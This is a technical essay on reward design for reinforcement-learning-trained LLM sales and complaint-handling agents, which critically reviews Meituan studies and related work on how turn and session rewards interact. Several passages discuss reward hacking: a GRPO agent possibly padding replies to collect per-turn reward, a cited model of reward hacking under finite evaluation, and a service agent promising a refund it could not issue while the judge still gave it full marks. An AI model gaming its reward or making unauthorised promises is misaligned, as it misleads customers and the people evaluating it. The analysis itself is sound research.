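Suppose a restaurant owner wants to understand a contract, and the agent gives three useful explanations of 60 tokens each. With a target of 30 tokens and a spread of 15, each explanation scores $\exp(-900/450) = 0.14$, whereas a 30-token reply would score 1. The three together lose about 2.6 points. If they raise the chance of a sale by 5 percentage points and a sale is worth $\alpha$ points, they pay only when

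$$0.05\,\alpha > 2.6, \quad \text{that is, when } \alpha > 52.$$

The break-even value of a sale is the turn reward lost divided by the increase in the probability of a sale. It depends on both the spread of the length score and how persuasive the explanations are.

| Spread of the length score | Break-even if the chance of a sale rises by 2 points | By 5 points | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
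| 10 tokens | 148 | 59 | 30 |
| 15 tokens | 130 | 52 | 26 |
| 20 tokens | 101 | 41 | 20 |

A designer might reasonably set the reward for a sale at 1, the same as for one reply of perfect length. The explanations would then reduce the total reward even if they turned a certain refusal into a certain sale. A much larger reward for a sale avoids this, but it also increases the number of false promises whose penalties a sale can offset.

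The agent could avoid the low reward for a long explanation by splitting it into two 30-token replies, which would earn 2 points instead of 0.14 if the owner stays on the line. The designers might prefer this, since people explain contracts in pieces on the phone. Splitting does not help when an answer makes no sense in halves, or when an impatient customer hangs up before the second half.

### Groups of conversations with no sale

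GRPO compares conversations within a group, so it can learn about selling only from groups in which some conversations end in a sale and others do not. With a conversion rate of 22 per cent and groups of four, 37 per cent of groups ($0.78^4$) would contain no sale if all customers were equally likely to buy. If half of the customers converted at 4 per cent and half at 40 per cent, the average would still be 22 per cent, but 49 per cent of groups would contain no sale.

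If the agent also earns turn rewards, GRPO ranks the four failed conversations by their rule scores alone. Normalisation then makes their advantages as large as those in a group with a sale. For example, turn rewards of 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Totals of 5, 6, 7 and 8 would give the same advantages, although the differences between them are ten times as large. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same effect with noisy rewards, where dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even very small differences to around 1.

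Raising the reward for a sale has no effect on a group of conversations that contains no sales. For example, suppose half of all conversations include the three explanations and convert at 24.5 per cent, while the rest convert at 19.5 per cent. The explanations lower the turn reward by 2.6 points, and turn rewards otherwise vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that the reward for a sale is large enough to decide the ranking in every group that contains both sales and failures. Training favours the explanations if conversations that include them have a higher average advantage than the rest. The table gives approximate contributions to this difference in average advantage.

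| Conversations per group | Groups with no sale | Contribution of groups with a sale | Contribution of groups with no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | +0.08 | −0.23 |
| 8 | 14% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 16 | 2% | +0.11 | −0.01 |

With groups of four, training discourages the explanations however much a sale is worth. With eight, the two effects roughly cancel, and with sixteen, training favors the explanations. The result would change if turn rewards varied much more for other reasons, because the reward lost by explaining would then be harder to detect. In groups of four, the standard deviation would have to be about 9 for the two effects to balance.

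PPO is less prone to this weakness because its value function predicts the chance of a sale. If it predicts 22 per cent and the customer refuses, the lost sale gives the agent a negative advantage, even if every other conversation in the batch also failed. The Meituan agent uses PPO, so the missing signal is less of a danger for it than for the GRPO model in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

### How a large bonus drowns out the rules

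A reward that rarely arrives but is very large has a high variance. Yang and colleagues base their theoretical case on this. If a program adds the two advantages before normalising them, they argue, the update is proportional to

$$\frac{A_{\text{turn}} + A_{\text{session}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{turn}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{session}}^2}},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding advantage. When $\sigma_{\text{session}}$ is much larger than $\sigma_{\text{turn}}$, the contribution of the turn rules shrinks towards zero. This predicts rule neglect.

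Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a more precise version for GRPO. For very large groups, the correlation between one reward $R_i$ and the final advantage $A$ is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is simply $\sigma_i/\sigma$, so the reward that varies most has the most influence.

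If a sale is worth $\alpha$ points and the conversion rate is 22 per cent, the sale reward has a standard deviation of $\alpha\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.78}$, or about $0.41\alpha$. If turn rewards per conversation have a standard deviation of 3, they have the same influence as the sale reward when a sale is worth about 7 points, and more influence when it is worth less. The next table treats the two rewards as uncorrelated and adds the average effect of the three explanations on total reward.

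| Value of a sale | Correlation of advantage with turn rewards | Correlation of advantage with sale reward | Average effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.14 | −2.5 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −1.6 |
| 52 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.00 | +2.4 |

When a sale is worth 20 points, it dominates the updates by the usual measure, yet explaining contracts still loses the agent more turn reward than it gains, because dividing both rewards by the same number does not change their relative value. High variance comes mostly from luck, such as whether the simulated customer was eager to buy, and luck does not teach the agent to explain contracts.

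Luck in making sales makes the rules harder to learn. Without a sale reward, the 2.6-point difference in turn reward would reach twice its standard error after about 11 conversations with explanations and 11 without. Adding a 52-point reward for a sale to the total raises this to about 560 of each.

One of Ichihara and colleagues' experiments isolates this effect. An agent chose among 50 options, each of which gave three rewards with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO failed to learn the less noisy rewards or learned them slowly. The cause was noise rather than conflict between goals, because the options had the same average ranking on all three rewards.

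In the translation experiment, the rewards did conflict. Small language models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For the Sarashina model, the readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward throughout training. GRPO raised the model's readability score from 0.70 to 0.86, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. An LLM judge still preferred the trained model's translations 66 per cent of the time, so the shift towards readability did not make the result worse overall. For a Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the judge preferred the trained model's output only 36 per cent of the time. In one example, the trained Llama model produced a simple English sentence instead of Japanese.

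*Two is better than one* (2026) isolates the effect of normalising two rewards before adding them rather than after. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model each way, keeping the overall size of the advantages the same. Accuracy held up when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and then gradually fell when they were added first. Neither of these papers involves sales conversations, but both support the claim that a reward's variance affects how much a model learns from it.

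If good rule scores and sales tend to occur in different conversations, their covariance is negative and the agent is more likely to neglect the rules. Suppose a sale is worth 20 points, so that the sale reward has a standard deviation of 8.3, and its correlation with the turn reward is −0.4. The numerator for turn rewards becomes $9 - 9.9 = -0.9$, and training on the total makes good rule scores less likely on average. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that a negative covariance can also shrink the common denominator, which enlarges noise. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of −0.9, their total has a standard deviation of only 1.3, compared with 4.2 if they are uncorrelated. The same difference in total reward therefore produces an advantage more than three times as large.

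Once rewards are added together, the total no longer shows which rewards produced it. If a sale is worth 5 points, a conversation with 9 points of turn reward and no sale has the same total as one with 4 points of turn reward and a sale. GRPO gives both the same advantage. *GDPO* (2026) measures this loss by counting how many different advantages the algorithm can assign, and finds that normalising each reward separately preserves many more of them.

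Yang and colleagues say in their theory that the high-variance sale reward suppresses the turn rules, but in discussing their results they say that stable turn rewards dilute the signal from successful sales. Either could be true, depending on the weights and the groups, and nobody can check which applied without the missing numbers. The deduction for violations makes the effect even harder to determine, because it is part of the session reward and may vary more than the sale itself.

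### Rewards that pay for longer or shorter calls

In a real call, the agent can influence the number of turns, so positive rewards at each turn encourage it to keep talking, while penalties encourage it to end the call. If every call had the same number of turns, adding one point to each turn's reward would not change which agent scored best.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning algorithms, includes a minimal example in which an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The agent should stay as long as possible if every step gives a reward of +1, and leave immediately if every step gives a reward of −1.

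In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents learned from demonstrations, and a second network rewarded them for behaving like the demonstrator. When the rewards were always positive, agents failed every task and stayed until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task called GoToDoor, where an episode could also end in failure, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than neutral rewards did. Sales calls are like GoToDoor because they can also end in failure, when the customer refuses or hangs up.

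Earlier dialogue systems mostly used per-turn penalties. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a small penalty per turn and a large reward for success as the typical design for systems that help people complete a task. The paper's telephone system, which gave information about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge, earned 20 points for a successful call and lost one point per turn. Under this reward, an extra question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

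Whether an extra turn should earn a reward or a penalty depends on the purpose of the conversation. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (2021) notes that designers penalise extra questions in a system that fills in a form, but reward longer conversations in a system meant for chatting. A sales call has elements of both, since the agent needs time to persuade the customer but should not waste the customer's time.

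In *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) tested how large the success reward should be. They warned that too small a reward could lead a system to offer unsuitable solutions before it had understood the user's needs, and that too large a reward could let it irritate users, for example by asking them to repeat themselves, as long as the dialogue eventually succeeded. They trained systems for six tasks with simulated users, first with the standard reward of 20 and then with a reward chosen for each task. The penalty stayed at one point per turn. The last column applies the standard reward to their published averages.

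| Task | New success reward | Success rate, old → new | Turns, old → new | Score under the original reward, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8% → 86.2% | 6.4 → 6.3 | 11.4 → 10.9 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1% → 79.8% | 8.1 → 8.2 | 6.9 → 7.8 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4% → 65.7% | 8.5 → 9.1 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7% → 69.4% | 8.0 → 8.0 | 5.3 → 5.9 |
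| Televisions | 30 | 75.7% → 80.5% | 7.4 → 7.4 | 7.7 → 8.7 |
| Laptops | 47 | 44.6% → 54.6% | 7.5 → 8.7 | 1.4 → 2.2 |

Success rose in all five tasks where the team increased the reward for success. In four of these tasks, the new system also scores higher under the old reward, and in the fifth the scores are level. In those four, agents trained on the old reward would have scored higher by behaving like the new system, but they had not learned to do so within 4,000 dialogues. The low success reward therefore seems to have done more harm by hindering learning than by making short, unsuccessful dialogues score higher.

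The Meituan turn reward can encourage either longer or shorter calls. Each reply that passes the gate earns up to 1 point, so three extra 30-token replies are worth as much as raising the chance of a 52-point sale by 5.8 percentage points. An agent likely to fail the gate repeatedly, losing 2 points each time, would do better to end the call. Calls did not get longer in the published tests, where the final agent averaged 9.9 turns, compared with 11.4 for the fine-tuned model.

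### Discounting by the turn or by the token

Discounting reduces the value of a sale more than that of any other reward, because the sale comes last. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a sale ten turns away keeps $0.99^{10}$, or 90 per cent, of its value. But a language model writes one token at a time, and a training program may treat each token as a step. Ten replies of 30 tokens make 300 steps, and $0.99^{300}$ is only 5 per cent. A 52-point sale would then be worth about 2.5 points at the start of the call, less than the reward for three replies of perfect length. The score for the first reply, which arrives after 30 tokens, keeps 74 per cent of its value.

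In generalised advantage estimation, the weight $\lambda$ further shrinks the direct signal from a later reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the combined factor is 0.94 per step. After ten turns, 54 per cent of the direct signal remains, and after 300 tokens almost none does. Early replies then get credit for a sale only through the value function.

Some designers discount later rewards on purpose. *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning* (2016) gave its dialogue system 1 point for completing a task and nothing otherwise, with a discount of 0.95 per turn to encourage faster completion. Success after five turns is worth 0.77 and success after ten is worth 0.60. The discount has much the same purpose as a penalty per turn, but a failed conversation scores zero however short it is.

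Yang and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 for the session reward, so credit for a sale reaches every earlier reply undiminished. Discounting therefore can't make per-turn rewards outweigh the sale in their agent, though it could in an agent that uses a single factor below 1 for all its rewards.

### The employee who is paid for what can be measured

Economists studied a similar problem in human workers long before companies trained chatbots. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher with a strong incentive to raise scores may neglect everything else.

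In their model, an employee divides effort between a measured task, $t_1$, and an unmeasured one, $t_2$, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The employer receives a benefit $B(t_1, t_2)$ and pays a rate $a$ for each unit of measured performance. The employee works on the measured task until an extra unit of effort costs as much as it pays. If measurement is free of error and the employee puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate for the employer is

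$$a = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the employee does more of it. $C_{12}$ measures how much the cost of effort on one task rises with effort on the other. The tasks are substitutes if $C_{12}$ is positive and complements if it is negative. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same distinction in a model of how AI systems respond to rewards.

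Suppose both benefits equal 1. If $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.8, the employer should pay 0.2 instead of 1 for measured work, because a higher rate would draw too much effort away from the unmeasured task. If the ratio is −0.5, the employer should pay 1.5, because measured work makes the unmeasured task easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is best in an extreme case, where a building contractor's courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure, while the completion date is easy to measure. Any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to neglect everything else. A fixed wage works because the model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide their effort among tasks as the customer wishes.

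A sales agent is similarly limited. If a reply earns full marks only at 30 tokens, a friendly opening leaves fewer tokens for explaining the price. The Meituan agent's training was also limited to 70 updates. The fine-tuned model resembles the contractor on a fixed wage because it answers customers' questions even before it receives any reward.

The analogy fails in several places. Unlike an employee, a chatbot does not dislike effort or risk. Some rules do not compete with selling, and avoiding repetition may even free tokens for a better explanation. A sale can be measured, although the result comes late and is rarely positive, whereas the teacher's unmeasured task never affects pay. The employee in the model already knows how effort affects pay, while a chatbot has to learn this from noisy conversations. The model can therefore explain a badly chosen reward for a sale, but not the lack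 of a signal when every conversation in a group fails.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort. Its behaviour depends on the reward in proportion $\lambda$ and on the designer's aims it has already absorbed in proportion $1-\lambda$. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in advantage estimation.) If a quality has a true weight $w_i$ for the designer and a weight $r_i$ in the reward, the agent acts as though its weight were $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$. If the reward leaves the quality out, only $(1-\lambda)w_i$ remains.

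Suppose a designer gives two qualities a weight of 1 each, but the reward gives one a weight of 3 and the other 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent acts on weights of 2 and 0.5. If the quality achieved is the square root of the effort spent, the agent puts 16 times as much effort into the rewarded quality and delivers 14 per cent less total value than an even split would.

Wang and Huang's main result concerns unmeasured qualities, but one of its corollaries fits the sales agent better. If effort is equally productive across qualities, an agent puts too little effort into a measured quality that is rewarded below its true worth, such as a sale whose reward is set too low. The result depends on the assumption of a fixed budget, which makes every quality compete for effort by definition, and the paper reports no experiments.

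### When good rules help the sale

Conversational rules usually help to sell, which is the strongest reason to doubt the argument. Customers dislike long speeches and repetition, so a rule against either should keep more of them on the line. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula supports rewarding such rules strongly when the tasks are complements. Under Ichihara and colleagues' theorem, a positive covariance between the two rewards also makes both more influential. In these cases, turn rewards may guide the agent towards a sale before it has seen enough sales to learn from them.

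A rule can help overall and still do harm at the point where training ends up. Wang and Huang argue that overlap between measured and unmeasured qualities weakens the distortion but removes it only if the overlap is perfect. Suppose an agent that uses 120 tokens per reply sells to 16 per cent of customers, one that uses 40 sells to 22 per cent, and one that uses 30 sells to 20 per cent. On a length score with a spread of 15, they score about 0, 0.8 and 1. The correlation between length score and conversion across the three agents is 0.87, so a company that checked it would conclude that the rule helps, even though the highest-scoring agent sells less than the 40-token agent.

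Early in training, cutting replies from 120 tokens to 40 raises both the length score and the conversion rate. Cutting them further, to 30, adds 2 points of turn reward over a ten-turn call but lowers the conversion rate by 2 percentage points. The agent still gets more total reward from this last cut unless the reward for a sale is more than about 100 points.

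## What experiments on sales and service agents show

The direct test for crowding out is to compare an agent trained with turn rewards to one trained for equally long without them. Yang and colleagues did not run this comparison for Meituan's sales agent. All but one of their reinforcement-learning models received both kinds of reward, and the exception differed in other ways too. Their results are still useful because the turn rewards probably had more influence in some models than in others. A second Meituan team came closer to this test by training a customer-service agent with and without each reward.

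### Results for the Meituan sales agent

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on the 31,000 recorded dialogues, then compared four ways of training it further with reinforcement learning. REINFORCE++ adds the rewards together, GRPO compares conversations within a group, and GDPO normalises each reward separately. Their own method, Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment (DuCA), uses PPO with one value function for the turn rewards and another for the session reward. It normalises the two sets of advantages separately and adds them with equal weight. They also tested two off-the-shelf models, DeepSeek-R1 and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat.

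The customers in the test were simulated, and an LLM judge scored the conversations. The figures below are percentages, except for the compliance score and the number of turns. The paper gives no formulas for the style measures, so some labels are interpretations of its abbreviations.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | LongCat | Fine-tuned only | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | GDPO | DuCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
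| Conversion rate | 22.85 | 19.99 | 22.23 | 21.51 | 22.88 | 22.51 | 24.44 |
| Compliance score | 65.13 | 70.17 | 59.11 | 61.32 | 65.40 | 68.53 | 66.72 |
| Turns per call | 9.85 | 9.27 | 11.41 | 11.18 | 12.49 | 12.19 | 9.91 |
| Repetition within a reply | 35.19 | 3.02 | 9.37 | 8.34 | 5.48 | 6.48 | 4.20 |
| Repetition between turns | 1.01 | 23.13 | 35.87 | 30.17 | 15.29 | 17.22 | 2.71 |
| Repeated openings | 7.69 | 39.10 | 52.30 | 50.34 | 47.76 | 50.03 | 34.44 |
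| Filler | 59.82 | 33.35 | 51.70 | 54.69 | 61.19 | 55.96 | 49.21 |
| Customer detects a bot | 2.50 | 5.92 | 10.59 | 9.99 | 9.28 | 8.41 | 6.11 |
| Customer's attitude improves | 42.74 | 43.65 | 43.59 | 43.62 | 43.30 | 44.11 | 44.61 |

DuCA had the highest conversion rate, 2.21 percentage points above the fine-tuned model. The paper's reported gain of 6.82 per cent is relative to GRPO and amounts to 1.56 percentage points. The other three reinforcement-learning methods were within 0.8 points of the fine-tuned model, and REINFORCE++ was below it. DeepSeek-R1, which had not been trained on Meituan's calls, had the same conversion rate as GRPO.

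This table shows little sign that the per-turn rules hurt sales. All four reinforcement-learning methods reduced repetition, and three of them also raised conversion. Customers also detected the bot less often when the trained models repeated themselves less, so the limit on repetition seems to have worked as intended. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception, since it repeated itself within replies far more than any other model, yet customers detected it least often.

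The GRPO model is the most likely case of an agent exploiting a per-turn rule. Its calls grew from 11.4 turns to 12.5, and its filler rose from 52 to 61 per cent, the highest figure in the table. An agent that earns up to 1 point for each 30-token reply could raise its score by padding short replies and keeping the customer talking. But DeepSeek-R1 used almost as much filler without training on these rewards, and the GRPO model sold slightly more than the fine-tuned one. Without figures for reply length, it is unclear whether the GRPO model exploited the rule.

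### Which reward dominated?

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues attribute the problems caused by adding session and turn rewards together to the session reward, but in their analysis of training they attribute them to the turn rewards. Normalising the rewards separately should make the agent follow the turn rules better if the session reward had been dominating, or improve conversion and compliance, the two parts of the session reward, if the turn rewards had been. The team tested this by training a version of DuCA that adds the rewards before normalising them. The last column of the table describes another version, trained only on single turns.

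| Measure | DuCA | Rewards added first | Single-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 24.44 | 24.13 | 21.64 |
| Compliance score | 66.72 | 64.09 | 60.09 |
| Turns per call | 9.91 | 10.31 | 12.02 |
| Repetition within a reply | 4.20 | 1.87 | 8.94 |
| Repetition between turns | 2.71 | 1.68 | 41.75 |
| Repeated openings | 34.44 | 36.64 | 57.41 |
| Filler | 49.21 | 52.49 | 45.71 |
| Customer detects a bot | 6.11 | 7.35 | 10.34 |
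| Customer's attitude improves | 44.61 | 43.83 | 43.84 |

The results favour the second explanation. When the rewards were added first, the resulting agent repeated itself less than DuCA but sold slightly less and broke more compliance rules. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues conclude that this agent settled into a safe but rigid way of talking that failed to persuade customers. This is the study's closest match to crowding out, and it is the opposite of what the abstract and the theoretical argument for DuCA predict.

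This agent is an imperfect example of crowding out, which requires an agent that still serves the purpose of the rule. A limit on repetition is partly meant to make the agent sound human, and customers recognised this agent as a bot more often than they recognised DuCA (7.35 against 6.11 per cent), though less often than the fine-tuned model (10.59 per cent). Compared with the model before training, the agent followed the rule better and sounded more human, but reducing repetition further may have stopped helping.

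The agent also may not have earned more turn reward than DuCA. The gate in the turn reward penalises repetition only above a limit of 0.4. If the published figures are average overlaps, both agents were far below that limit and the gate did not distinguish between them. If the figures are shares of replies that repeat something, the gaps of 2.33 percentage points within replies and 1.03 between turns add up to a difference of at most about one failed reply in every three calls. Each failed reply lowers the reward by at most 3 points (a penalty of 2 instead of a reward of up to 1), so the difference is worth at most about 1 point per call. A modest difference in length scores over ten replies could cancel it.

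Conversion fell by only 0.31 points when the program added the rewards before normalising them, so that version kept 86 per cent of DuCA's gain over the fine-tuned model. It also reduced repetition between turns by 89 per cent relative to GRPO, more than the 82 per cent the abstract reports for DuCA. Separate normalisation therefore cannot explain DuCA's large drop in repetition, and it explains at most a fifth of DuCA's lead in conversion over GRPO.

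GDPO gives further reason for doubt, because it also normalises the rewards separately, yet its conversion rate was 0.37 points lower than GRPO's and it repeated itself slightly more. Yang and colleagues describe a "strategic collapse" in GDPO's conversion during training, though its final rate was above the fine-tuned model's. Separate normalisation went with a small gain in one comparison and a small loss in the other. DuCA's remaining advantage over GRPO and GDPO may come from its value functions, which neither uses. One possible reason is the missing signal in groups without a sale, but the team did not test this.

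### The case of REINFORCE++

REINFORCE++ seems to have learned little from either reward, which fits unstable training better than reward hacking. Yang and colleagues call its drop in compliance a "reward hacking trap", but compliance belongs to the session reward, so the drop is not evidence that REINFORCE++ was collecting turn rewards. An agent exploiting the turn rules should also have reduced repetition between turns by more than the final figures show. Repetition fell only from 35.87 to 30.17 per cent, a much smaller improvement than under any other reinforcement-learning method.

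The final compliance score of 61.32 is also puzzling because it is higher than the fine-tuned model's 59.11, despite a drop that the paper calls catastrophic. Either the model recovered or the table describes it at an earlier point in training. The paper does not state which step the table uses, and the choice affects the comparison because the version that first adds the rewards keeps up with DuCA early on but falls behind after step 60. The settings limit training to 70 steps, yet the appendix describes the curves for these versions as running to 80.

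It is also unclear how REINFORCE++ differs from the version compared with DuCA in the main ablation, which adds the rewards before normalising them. The appendix labels that version "rpp_baseline", which looks like shorthand for REINFORCE++. The two are almost certainly different models, because they convert 24.13 and 21.51 per cent of customers. If both add the same rewards together, something else in the training accounts for the 2.62-point gap, which is more than eight times the effect of separate normalisation.

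The paper also has smaller reporting discrepancies. The text gives compliance scores of up to 77.23 for the off-the-shelf models, but the highest in the table is 70.17. The abstract presents its results as improvements over GRPO, but the 27.35 per cent reduction in bot detection is relative to GDPO. Relative to GRPO, it would be 34 per cent. Neither error changes the conclusions, but both are reasons to be careful with gaps of a few tenths of a point.

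### Training on one reply at a time

The version trained on single turns converted 21.64 per cent of customers, fewer than the fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to "turn-level dominance". If they are right, this is the most direct evidence that scoring single replies harms sales.

However, this version was not trained on the same turn rules. Its reward was a weighted sum of compliance and conversion scores for a single turn, so the team had changed both the reward and the length of the conversations. Its repetition between turns rose to 41.75 per cent, above the fine-tuned model's 35.87. If a rule against repetition had dominated training, repetition would have fallen. It probably rose because training on one reply at a time does not expose the agent to the consequences of repeating itself.

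The result does support the narrower claim that a judge who scores a single reply for its contribution to a sale may reward a strong pitch and miss the value of a question that helps the sale several turns later. This problem comes from judging too early and could occur without any rule about length or repetition. To isolate the effect of the rules, the team could have removed the length score and the gate but kept the full conversations and the session reward.

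### Could the differences be chance?

Yang and colleagues do not report the number of test conversations, any margins of error or whether they trained each model more than once. They write that DuCA "significantly outperforms" the others but give no significance test.

With 1,000 calls for each model, the standard error of a difference between two conversion rates near 24 per cent would be about 1.9 percentage points, and DuCA's lead over GRPO would be less than one standard error. The next table shows the number of calls needed for each gap to equal twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

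| Comparison | Gap in conversion, in points | Calls needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| DuCA and single-turn training | 2.80 | 1,800 |
| DuCA and the fine-tuned model | 2.21 | 2,900 |
| DuCA and GRPO | 1.56 | 5,900 |
| Fine-tuned model and REINFORCE++ | 0.72 | 26,000 |
| DuCA and adding the rewards first | 0.31 | 153,000 |

Simulated calls are cheap, so a test with several thousand is plausible, and using the same customer profiles for every model could reduce the number needed. A test large enough to confirm the last gap is less plausible, and even that would show only that two particular models differ. Retraining the same agent with a different random seed can change its conversion rate, and the paper doesn't indicate by how much.

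A difference of 0.31 percentage points could still matter commercially, because a company that calls 100,000 customers would make 310 more sales. But the study's results are also consistent with no effect, or with a small effect in the opposite direction.

### A service agent trained with and without each reward

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained an agent to handle complaints about food deliveries, such as late, damaged or missing orders. All the authors work at Meituan, so the study is not independent of the company behind the sales agent. The service agent can talk to the customer or issue a voucher, and the company wants it to issue vouchers in fewer than 30 per cent of conversations.

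The training combined three signals. The session reward was the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end. The turn reward came from a language model that scored each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 against written norms for the approach to each type of customer, the stage of the conversation, the general quality of the reply and the business rules for complaints. The general quality norm resembled the sales agent's rules, because a reply scored 0 if it had three or more sentences or mechanically repeated earlier wording. The third signal was a penalty for issuing vouchers, which the program adjusted during training.

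The team removed these signals from a seven-billion-parameter model and tested each version three times on 80 simulated customers. Satisfaction is scored from 1 to 5. Another LLM judge assigns the logic score, from 0 to 12, based on how well the agent understands the customer and follows company procedure.

| Training | Satisfaction | Logic score | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
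| Fine-tuning only | 2.00 | 9.64 | 41.7% |
| Turn norms only | 2.42 | 10.21 | 41.2% |
| All three signals | 2.74 | 10.07 | 30.8% |

The agent trained only on conversational norms had the best logic score, but it satisfied customers less than the full agent did and gave away more vouchers. Gao and colleagues conclude that it optimised the norms without solving customers' problems, which is fair when it is compared with the full agent. But it scored 0.42 points higher on satisfaction than the fine-tuned model while issuing about the same number of vouchers. Training on conversational norms therefore helped with the business goal even though the reward didn't include that goal.

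The two agents differ in both the session reward and the voucher penalty, so the table does not isolate the effect of the session reward. Another version, trained on the session reward and the norms but without the voucher penalty, scored 2.60 for satisfaction and issued vouchers in 38.8 per cent of conversations. Adding the session reward to the norms therefore raised satisfaction by 0.18 points. The voucher penalty accounts for 8.0 of the 10.4 percentage points by which voucher use fell.

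These figures also cast doubt on part of the paper's explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the 38.8 per cent to an agent that raised customer satisfaction by handing out compensation. But the fine-tuned model and the agent trained only on norms both issued slightly more vouchers, and their customers were less satisfied.

### A direct test of crowding out

Gao and colleagues report the most useful comparison for crowding out but do not emphasise it. Their standard GRPO agent, which they describe as having only outcome feedback, reached a satisfaction score of 2.67. The agent trained with both satisfaction and turn norms, but no voucher penalty, scored 2.60. If the GRPO agent also trained without the penalty, the gap of 0.07 is an estimate of how much the turn rewards lowered satisfaction.

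This difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The full agent's satisfaction score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the three test runs. If the other versions varied as much, the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 0.08, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.1. The 0.18-point benefit of the session reward is just over two standard errors, and the 0.42-point gain from norms alone is about five. These margins cover only chance variation between conversations with the same 80 customers, not the variation that a different set of customers or a second round of training could add.

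The turn rewards improved logic scores, as intended. The full agent scored 10.07, while the GRPO agent and the full method without the turn norms both scored 9.56. The norms-only agent scored 10.21, but its lead over the full agent is well within the noise.

The way Gao and colleagues add up rewards may be one reason that turn rewards did not visibly crowd out the session reward. They add the final satisfaction score to the reward for every turn, so its share does not shrink as the conversation gets longer. In the sales examples, the reward for a sale is added only once, while turn rewards are added for each of ten replies. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that receive the session reward only once.

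The logic score checks much the same things as the turn norms, including whether the agent adapts to the type of customer and follows the stages of a complaint. This overlap matters more than the score's margin of error, because an agent trained on the norms is close to being tested on its own reward. The judge can also miss serious failures. In one published conversation, the seven-billion-parameter agent deals with an angry customer who refuses to send a photo of the food. The agent ends by promising to start a refund immediately, although it has no power to issue refunds and its instructions forbid it from promising what it cannot deliver. The scoring guide deducts a point for a refund promise, but the judge gave the conversation 12 out of 12 for logic, and Gao and colleagues present it as an example of good policy enforcement.

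The judge that scored single replies could detect this mistake. In another example, a weaker assistant promises a refund and receives 0 on all four norms. A high logic score at the end of a conversation therefore does not prove that the agent has followed the rules the turn reward was meant to teach.

### Evidence from other agents

Nobody outside Meituan seems to have published a replication of the sales study. An exact replication would be difficult because the starting model is proprietary and the simulator is internal to the company. Other researchers have recently trained similar agents, but to study different questions.

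The car-sales agent in *IB-RL* is the most similar. Its reward gave a weight of 0.2 to a score for individual turns and 0.8 to the outcome, which was whether the customer agreed to exchange contacts on the messaging service WeChat. The test was much better documented than Meituan's, with 500 customer profiles, three calls to each and significance tests that accounted for the repeated calls. *IB-RL* reports the share of customers who agreed in at least one, at least two and all three calls, and the average of these shares is the success rate per call. For the larger, nine-billion-parameter model, this rate rose from 30 per cent after fine-tuning to 53 per cent with the best conventional reinforcement learning and 59 per cent with the paper's own method, which trains the simulated customer alongside the agent.

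A modest turn reward did not prevent a large rise in simulated success. We don't know whether the agent would have done better without it, because the published ablations test how the agent and the simulated customer learn from each other and leave the two weights unchanged.

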